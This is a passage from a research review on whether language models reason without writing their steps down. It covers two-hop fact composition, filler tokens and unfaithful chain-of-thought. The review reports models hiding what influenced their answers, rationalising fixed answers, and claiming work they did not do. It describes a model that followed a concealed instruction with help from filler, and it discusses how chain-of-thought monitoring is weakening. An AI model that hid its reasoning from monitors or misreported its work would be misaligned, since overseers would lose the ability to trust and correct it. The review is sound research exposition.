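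If large models work in the same way, the upper layers would have identified Spielberg but could not look up his birth year, 1946. Writing his name would solve this, because the name would re-enter the network at the first layer, where the lookup works.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit without having the model write anything. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the network twice, feeding the result of the first run into the second. This design, called a looped transformer, let the second run use the same lookup as the first, and the network succeeded on all four kinds of question.

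Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a design that imitates writing even more closely. They gave small networks questions whose linking entity had never played that role in training. A standard eight-layer transformer and a plain looped one each answered at most 1.2 percent correctly, although Zhang and Chen note that looped networks can succeed with many more two-hop examples. They then built looped networks that convert the first run's prediction of the linking entity into the form it would have as an input token and pass it to the second run. Trained only to predict answers, two of the three versions got nearly every question right.

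Language models, however, learn to predict every token, not just the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained their networks that way, the skill declined. The version that retained it best reached an average peak of 78 percent, but its runs ended anywhere from 14 to 86 percent. During the decline, it could still recall both facts but again failed at the second hop. At least in networks this small, a model can learn to combine facts without writing them down and then get worse at it under the usual training objective.

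### What a model has to see in training

Karmim and colleagues asked whether better training data could close the gap. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, a friend, an enemy and a few other attributes, and trained small language models on their biographies. The models correctly answered 97 percent of one-hop questions but almost no two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

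The researchers then added two-hop facts about some of the people to the training text, in nine formats. The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy for those people to 76 percent. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every format, although with the best mixture the model correctly answered 82 percent of one-hop questions about them. Three-hop accuracy was close to zero for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

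Training on text that spelled out the link didn't help by itself. When the added facts always named the friend, two-hop accuracy stayed at 2 percent, even for the people those facts described. When the facts left the friend unnamed, accuracy reached 54 percent with ordinary sentences and 71 percent with a database-like format. If this holds for larger models, training on a lot of explicit reasoning won't by itself teach a model to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

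Tests that use invented facts may understate how well models combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in later training, but could sometimes combine one invented fact with one learned naturally. A model may be able to use a fact to answer more kinds of question if the fact appeared in thousands of contexts during training rather than only in a narrow set of sentences.

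Small models can also fail to combine facts in their context. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of real text. Each test prompt gave the birth years of three people, including Ann, and paired each with another person, for instance by stating that Bob and Ann share a birth year. The model then had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent, but most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

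The models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question about facts in the prompt, so models evidently can learn this skill with more scale or further training. Allen-Zhu recommends putting examples of reasoning over a prompt into the training data early. Until a model has learned to combine facts in its context, writing both facts down will help little unless the text also works through the steps one at a time.

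### Frontier models

Better models combine stored facts without writing them down. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model had to give its answer without writing anything first.

Greenblatt tried to rule out the shortcuts that had made earlier results hard to interpret. The facts in each question were largely unrelated, so a training document would rarely contain both. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president" because a model can treat that phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would make the first hop trivial.

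Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 percent of two-hop questions and 18 percent of three-hop questions correctly. When meaningless filler tokens followed the question, its scores rose to 60 and 34 percent. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent with the same filler, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 percent. Because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning couldn't be fully switched off, Greenblatt started its reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini 3 Pro's scores.

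With filler, one of the three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly asked for the flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod. But the model got the question wrong when the atomic number of nickel, 28, replaced Pushkin's age and made the state Texas, so it evidently has no dependable procedure for all questions of this form. Performance also depends on how familiar the facts are. Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 percent when Greenblatt chose facts that seemed more prominent.

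No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. If each of Gemini 3 Pro's joins succeeded 60 percent of the time, it would get 36 percent of three-hop questions and 22 percent of four-hop questions right. It actually got 34 percent of three-hop questions right, but fell to near chance at four hops. That fall looks more like a limit on how many joins the model can make than like the same risk of error at each join.

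Writing out the reasoning removed the limit almost entirely. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 without reasoning, answered more than 95 percent of the questions at every length when it could reason in text. It knew 99.7 percent of the individual facts. This is stronger evidence that writing helps than the comparison in *ImplicitHop* provides, because the questions and the model are the same and only the opportunity to write differs. At four hops, the writing must have contributed something the model couldn't supply in a single immediate answer.

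Putting the facts in the prompt made a difference here too. When Greenblatt included tables of all the possible facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones without written reasoning. The model only had to match text across table entries, so it didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

### Unwritten reasoning and pretraining

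The models that Greenblatt tested are now about a year old, and newer ones can probably do more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the ability to reason without writing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

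OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models instead increased models' ability to control what their reasoning text shows. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor, and expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

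*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers other evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at unwritten reasoning. Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep lowering perplexity, so this evidence suggests that models will answer more questions without written reasoning, even if nobody aims for that. But the evidence concerns unwritten reasoning in general and doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining stored facts.

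Architecture could matter more for two-hop questions than perplexity does. According to a news report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. In the small experiments, looping helped because the second pass could look up a fact using the same layers as the first. A large looped model might silently combine stored facts that a conventional model of similar quality could combine only by writing them down. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. That is consistent with more silent reasoning, but a model could also write down just as much of its reasoning and leave out the incriminating parts.

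Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested recent models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The newest closed models therefore probably combine facts without writing them down more often than the results for open models in *ImplicitHop* suggest.

### Adding facts and chaining them

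Some questions require several stored facts, none of which is needed to recall another. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao proposed testing whether models could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number (92) and Euler's age at death (76) without written reasoning. Gao expected them to keep struggling with such questions. A network can recall both numbers in parallel and then add them, and Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

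On a larger set of such sums, with the most favourable prompts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that can't begin until the sum is known. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3 percent and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0 percent. Both models presumably know the names of the elements, so most of the drop comes from the extra step.

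Weighing independent evidence is also a form of addition, so a model that can recall and add two numbers without writing them down may have enough depth to weigh two remembered pieces of evidence the same way. But none of these experiments tests that, because the facts in them are compatible. Uranium's atomic number doesn't conflict with Euler's age, and a model can answer every two-hop question without rejecting anything it has learned.

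Reconciling the tourist leaflet with what the model learned about the street in training requires more than combining stored facts. The model can simply copy the leaflet's answer, so it may never retrieve the direction it learned. If it does, it still has to choose between the two answers. A model could therefore be excellent at finding Nebraska's state flower and still follow whichever document it was given last.

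## What filler tokens show about hidden computation

Suppose the model in the hotel example recommends an open hotel more often when it first writes a paragraph comparing the guidebook with the notice. The argument in the paragraph may have made the difference. The paragraph also gave the model a few hundred more positions to compute over before answering, and those might have helped regardless of the words in them. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, and then making the model answer.

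### Parallel and serial computation

A network runs each dot through all its layers, as it does each word. At every layer, the computation at a dot's position can use the question and earlier dots, and the computation at the answer can use all of them. A hundred dots therefore give the network a hundred more places to look something up or compare two things, all at the same time.

But dots don't let the network carry a result back to the first layer, as writing the result down does. The dot is the same whatever the network computed at its position, so a result found at layer 40 is still available only to higher layers. In the earlier example of a network with 80 layers and four layers per step, writing 100 tokens allowed about 2,000 steps in a row. With 100 dots, the longest possible chain is 20 steps, the same as without dots, but the network can work on many such chains in parallel.

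Filler also has to come after the question, because each position can draw only on earlier ones. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers without reasoning. It got 71.8 percent right with no filler, 73.4 percent with the word "pause" repeated many times before the question, and 80.7 percent with the same filler after the question.

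### Teaching a small network to use dots

In the first tests, filler dots didn't help the model that Lanham and colleagues studied in 2023, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that a transformer can learn to use dots on problems that suit them.

In their main problem, called 3SUM, the network gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do their second digits.

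Checking every triple takes many comparisons but few sequential steps. The network can add a different pair at each dot, such as 75 and 22 at one and 75 and 13 at another. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third number completes the pair, and at the answer position it only has to check whether any dot had a match. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a four-layer network with 34 million parameters was always right with dots. Without them, it was right 66 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, although it had trained for five times as many steps.

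The network needed special training to do this. Half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots, in the same order for every problem. A network trained only on dots did no better than one without them. Pfau and colleagues also tried training on written reasoning more like a person's, in which the result of one step determined what to check next. In eight of nine runs, the network didn't learn to use dots this way.

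These results fit the theory. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of dots is limited in the same way as the circuit's size. With enough written reasoning, it can also solve problems that most researchers believe are outside TC⁰, such as checking whether two points in a large network are connected.

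Within TC⁰, filler probably helps with problems that have several nested quantifiers (phrases such as "there is" and "for every"). 3SUM has three, because the task is to decide whether there is a first number, a second and a third that sum to zero. For *k* nested quantifiers over *n* items, *n*ᵏ filler tokens are enough to give each combination of items its own position.

Lewis's contradiction has a similar form. His three beliefs about Princeton conflict only when all three are taken together, so someone searching a large stock of beliefs for contradictions like his would have to check triples. A network could in principle do that search while writing only a row of dots.

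### Filler in large models

By 2025, some large models benefited from filler tokens without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Opus 4.5 immediately answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. It solved 45.2 percent of them without filler and 51.0 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well.

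A commenter wondered whether accuracy had improved only because the mention of extra space led the model to think a correct answer was called for. Greenblatt then ran the test with a prompt that mentioned filler but didn't include any. Accuracy was 45.8 percent, so the improvement came from the tokens.

Filler made more difference when the model had to combine stored facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17 to 31 percent. Leo Gao had proposed a harder version of his question about uranium and Euler, asking which element's atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct answer, lead (number 82), in 20 percent of attempts without filler and 80 percent with it.

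Since nobody outside the companies can inspect the activations of Claude or Gemini, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, turned to two large open-weight models. The table shows how often each answered correctly without filler and with it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a given number to a stored fact | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two stored facts | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
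| Give a letter of an element's or capital's name (two-hop) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier version of the equations. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter questions but not on addition.

### What the network computes at the dots

Adding two stored facts is a simple case of combining. A typical question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. The prompt contains neither number, so the model has to recall that tungsten's is 74 and carbon's is 6, then add them to get 80. The prompt includes five worked examples, each with a question, filler and a bare numerical answer, followed by the new question, the filler and the word "Answer:". Kimi K2 improved to 35.6 percent when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 50.

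Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's activations. Normally, the network turns only the final layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens does the same with an earlier layer's activations, which shows what token the network would predict if it stopped there. With ten dots after the question, the first element's atomic number was readable mostly at the first few dots and the second element's at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

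When the model answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers were still readable, but the sum rarely was. Brauer and colleagues ranked numbers by how strongly they stood out in the activations across all the dots. The sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two in 21.7 percent of correct answers and only 2.0 percent of incorrect ones. Like the football fan, the model had both pieces of information but hadn't combined them. On the letter questions, the model sometimes failed at an earlier step. For capitals, the city's name was less often readable when the model got the letter wrong, so in some cases it had probably failed to recall the city.

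A number can be readable at a dot without the network using it. To test whether the network used it, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that shared the second element and differed in the first. They ran the model on one question but replaced its stored activations at the filler positions with those from the other. This raised the other question's answer from 88th to 18th place among the model's predictions for the next token. Replacing the activations at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93 percent of that rise, while replacing those at the remaining 41 had little effect.

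So the model did use what it had computed at the dots. But it gave the other question's answer in only 7.4 percent of cases. The model could still draw on the original question directly, and conflicting information from the two sources may have led it to an answer that matched neither question more often than to the other question's answer.

Brauer and colleagues used the equations to compare dots with written reasoning. One problem sets bec to 50 and cad to twice bec minus 21, then asks for twice cad minus 29. The intermediate values are 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. When DeepSeek V3 answered with no filler, intermediate values like these became readable one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value became readable just before the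 position where the model wrote it.

This is roughly what we would expect under the parallel account, in which filler gives an ordinary forward pass more room, while writing lets the model take one step at a time. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared averaged pictures from a single task. The result does show that filler can help with a short chain. These equations need only a few dependent steps and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so it may have had enough depth but too little room at one position to track several variables, some of them irrelevant.

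The computation may be recoverable from the model's activations even when the output shows only dots. Brauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet a list of the 50 tokens that stood out most in a model's activations, without the question or the answer, and asked which numbers that model was using. When the model had answered correctly, Sonnet named both atomic numbers in 82 percent of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 90 percent for Kimi K2. These rates fell to 39 and 28 percent when random numbers replaced the true ones in the list, so Sonnet was mostly picking out numbers that were in the list. A judgement that a notice is more reliable than a guidebook would probably be harder to recover this way, because no single token stands for it.

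### Where filler fails or misleads

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic with five to seven operations, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 10 percentage points on multiplication and 11 on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B gained on neither. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it got over 98 percent of both right without reasoning or filler.

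The largest gain in the study, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably mostly an artefact. The model often wrote out its working despite being told not to reason, and it did so in about 90 percent of runs when asked to generate counting filler. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those runs, which tends to leave the easier problems.

Some filler lowers accuracy. On multiplication, Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6 percent of problems correctly without filler but almost none after a list of animal names, because it dropped the short answer format and produced very long outputs. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2 to 31.8 percent, although it helped the model with competition problems. A model that does badly with filler may be reacting to a strange prompt, so its score doesn't measure how much it can compute silently.

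Results for smaller models vary just as much. Jang, Yang and Augenstein tested spaces, dots, dashes and other characters as filler tokens on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025). The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained far less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, about what guessing among four options would give.

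A gain from filler doesn't always come from work on the question, either. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and counting raised its accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When they blocked the filler positions from drawing on anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 percent. The model can't have been multiplying at positions that had no access to the numbers, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how it distributed its attention when it answered.

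In DeepSeek V3, by contrast, swapping the activations at particular dots moved the model towards a specific different answer, which could only happen if those activations carried information about the question. Without a test like that, an improvement of a few points from filler is weak evidence of hidden reasoning.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model follow a second instruction that its output wouldn't reveal. They told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5 percent of odd products without filler and 44.5 percent with it, and its accuracy on the problems it answered didn't fall. This rule needs very little computation, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are, so the model only has to check the last digit of each factor. Filler helped Opus 4.5 very little on harder rules, such as one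 about the remainder after dividing by 3.

### What this means for written reasoning

Filler makes one common inference unsafe. If a model does better after writing a paragraph, its words needn't have done the work, because meaningless tokens in the same place sometimes help too. An experimenter can allow for this by splitting the improvement in two, writing Y for accuracy:

Y(text) − Y(nothing) = [Y(filler) − Y(nothing)] + [Y(text) − Y(filler)]

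On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent when it could reason in writing, 45.4 percentage points more than without reasoning or filler. Filler accounts for 5.8 of those points, about an eighth, and the other 39.6 require something that filler didn't provide. The written reasoning could run to 12,000 tokens, far longer than the filler, but length doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Greenblatt extended the counting from 300 to 3,000, accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.2 percent.

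Filler also did little to help models chain many stored facts together. All the models Greenblatt tested stayed at or near chance on four-hop questions, even with filler. A chain that long probably requires a model to feed its intermediate results back in, which it can do by writing them out but not by producing dots. The written reasoning therefore probably contributes to the answer on problems like these.

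The filler term could still understate what extra positions contribute. Models are trained on far more sentences than rows of dots, so a sentence about one thing might serve as good filler for computing another. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use its reasoning this way. They gave it two school maths problems at a time and rewarded it for answering the second correctly, with a penalty if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. After training, it got 96.5 percent of the second problems right, but it did just as well when a single random token replaced its reasoning about the first. The test was mild because the model could still reason openly about the second problem.

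Repetition may also explain some of the apparent benefit of reconciling text. Greenblatt found that repeating a problem five times helped Opus 4.5 as much as filler did, and helped several weaker models more than filler did. When the network processes the start of the second copy, it can already use the whole first copy, including the end. A paragraph that reconciles two documents usually begins by restating their claims. That restatement could improve the answer even if the argument that follows has no effect. An experimenter could test this by keeping the restatement and replacing the argument with filler.

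None of these experiments involved conflicting information. But weighing independent evidence is a form of addition, so a model that can add two stored facts while writing only dots might also be able to choose between the guidebook and the notice without needing its written comparison. If the model can settle a conflict only by tracing a long program line by line, dots won't help and it has to write out the steps.

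## Reasoning written to support a conclusion already reached

A language model rationalizes when it writes reasoning to support an answer it has already settled on. In the hotel example, the model might follow the notice only because it came last in the prompt, and then write that the notice is more recent. The reasoning would read the same if the dates had determined the answer. To detect rationalization, researchers change something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, or that the model should mention if it does, and compare the answers with the stated reasons.

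### Influences that the text leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put biasing cues into prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer that an authority figure supposedly favoured. The cues shifted the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

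In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking text is no sign that the model has disclosed what influenced it.

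Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 newer open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged the hints in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for those that make it look as if the model has already given an answer. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

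A model's reasoning can also mention a hint that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer and searched both the reasoning and the answer for references to it. In 55.4 percent of cases, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't, and in 11.8 percent neither did. The search relied on keywords, so it would also have counted a sentence that mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

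Zaman and Srivastava regard many such omissions as mere incompleteness. They had three small models answer each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, that probability came close to 0.9 with 16 texts when the hint was a professor's opinion. Sampling more texts made little difference when metadata or black squares marked the hinted answer.

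The result for the professor's opinion is weaker than it sounds. If a model mentions a hint with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model mentions the hint in any one text with a probability *p* of only 0.13, the probability that it does so at least once in 16 independent attempts is 0.89. A user normally sees only one text, and about seven in eight would leave the hint out.

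### Yes to both questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might handle them differently from ordinary information. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found contradictory reasoning without using hints. They asked models whether X came out later than Y, or is longer or further south than Y, and separately asked the same question with X and Y swapped. Exactly one of the two answers should be yes, but models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

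The test used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as film release dates, book lengths and the locations of rivers and counties. Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately chose obscure films, books and places. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type could explain the error.

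| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretraining only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
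| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Reasoning models did better on the whole, but more reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to choose at least once in ten attempts on 27 percent of the questions with the 1,024-token limit. That share fell to 6.5 percent with the higher limit, and on some questions the model made up reasons for an answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

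Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers about two Californian ZIP codes closely resemble Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Asked whether 94531 is west of 95148, the model sometimes argued that ZIP codes rise from west to east, and answered yes. Asked whether 95148 is west of 94531, it sometimes argued that they rise from east to west, and again answered yes. It used these arguments in only two or three of ten answers to each question, but it never stated the rule that would have led it to answer no. In Elga and Rayo's terms, the two wordings are two choice conditions, whose rows contain opposite rules. The researchers chose in advance which change of wording to test, which weakens Norby's objection.

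In another pair, the model had the relevant facts but used them for only one of the two questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. Many of those answers included the argument that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

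Some contradictions of this kind may come from a missing belief rather than divided ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, judged that the Hindi film *Taal* came out later than the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* in 25 of 25 attempts, and that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal* in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 and changed the other date to fit its answer. But when the researchers asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it either said it didn't know or gave dates from 1987 to 2014. Claude seems to have had no belief about this film's date and to have made one up each time, unlike Lewis, who had firm beliefs about both the street and the railroad.

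#### Bias or recall

Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization. They propose that the wording of a question biases the model towards yes or no, and the model then produces an argument for that answer. They also consider a rival explanation, that the wording affects which facts the model recalls. In that case, the model's beliefs would be fragmented, but each text would accurately report the facts the model had used, much as Lewis could sincerely explain his route on Nassau Street and his route on the train.

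In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited different facts in the two versions but otherwise argued the same way, so these pairs can't easily separate the two accounts. Across the eight models with enough cases, a median of 18 percent of pairs kept the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall don't explain. The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, before it wrote any reasoning, how often it would answer yes to a given type of question. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation on question types it wasn't trained on. At least in that model, then, the leaning toward yes or no was present before the reasoning, but nobody has yet changed it to see whether the arguments change too.

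Ambiguous questions could account for some of the lower rates. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged that about 2 percent of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, and nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below 2 percent. One pair counted as unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about the area of Mérida, which different editions of Wikipedia give as 27 or 59 square kilometres. When the researchers compared only the latitudes of places at nearly the same longitude, and the longitudes of places at nearly the same latitude, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no unfaithful pairs, but 9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were still unfaithful. So the effect is well established for the weaker models but uncertain for the strongest ones.

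Arcuschin and colleagues also found responses in which a model claimed to have done work that the response didn't contain. One competition problem was to find every *n* for which some positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then reported a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded, correctly, that only *n* = 1 works. A model could similarly write that it has weighed two sources after quoting only one.

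### Reading the answer in advance and changing it

If a model has already settled on an answer, its activations should contain that answer before it writes any reasoning, and changing those activations should change both the answer and the reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested both predictions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of question with two possible answers: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

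Their probe was very simple. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and averaged them separately over training questions that the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and no (μ_no). The difference between the averages gives a direction:

**w** = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point along **w**. Cox and colleagues report its accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a question the model will answer yes scores higher than one it will answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They also removed the reasoning text, or replaced it with an incorrect one, and recorded how often the answer changed. The table shows the range across the five models:

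| Question type | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answer changed, text removed | Answer changed, incorrect text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On most tasks, then, the probe could predict the answer very well before the model had written anything. Cox and colleagues suggest that it did worse on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while writing. This fits the task averages, since reasoning raised accuracy most on logic, but it doesn't fit the individual models well. Reasoning improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic the most, from 65 to 90 percent, yet that model also had the highest AUC. Gemma 2 2B scored 62 percent with or without reasoning and had the lowest AUC. A low AUC can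 also mean that a model has no reliable way of answering, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

#### Steering towards the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues then took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed them towards the wrong answer. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations **x** at one layer with

**x** + α**w**

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to **w**. The difference was clearest in the two largest models. In the smaller ones, random pushes also flipped up to about half the answers, which is what one would expect if the push had simply reduced the model to guessing.

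Steering changed the model's reasoning text along with its answer. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi, the footballer, playing basketball was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and answered no, but with steering it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise from which the answer would follow.

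In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B was given the premise that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether it was plausible that limes are the cheapest. Under steering, it repeated that limes are the cheapest and concluded that the statement was implausible.

Many of the steered texts were less coherent than these. In a random sample of 200, a judge model classed 47 as confabulations, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both faults. Some of the last group were close to gibberish. Steering therefore produced a coherent argument for the wrong answer in roughly a quarter of the sample. When the judge classified the same texts again, 81.5 percent of its labels were unchanged.

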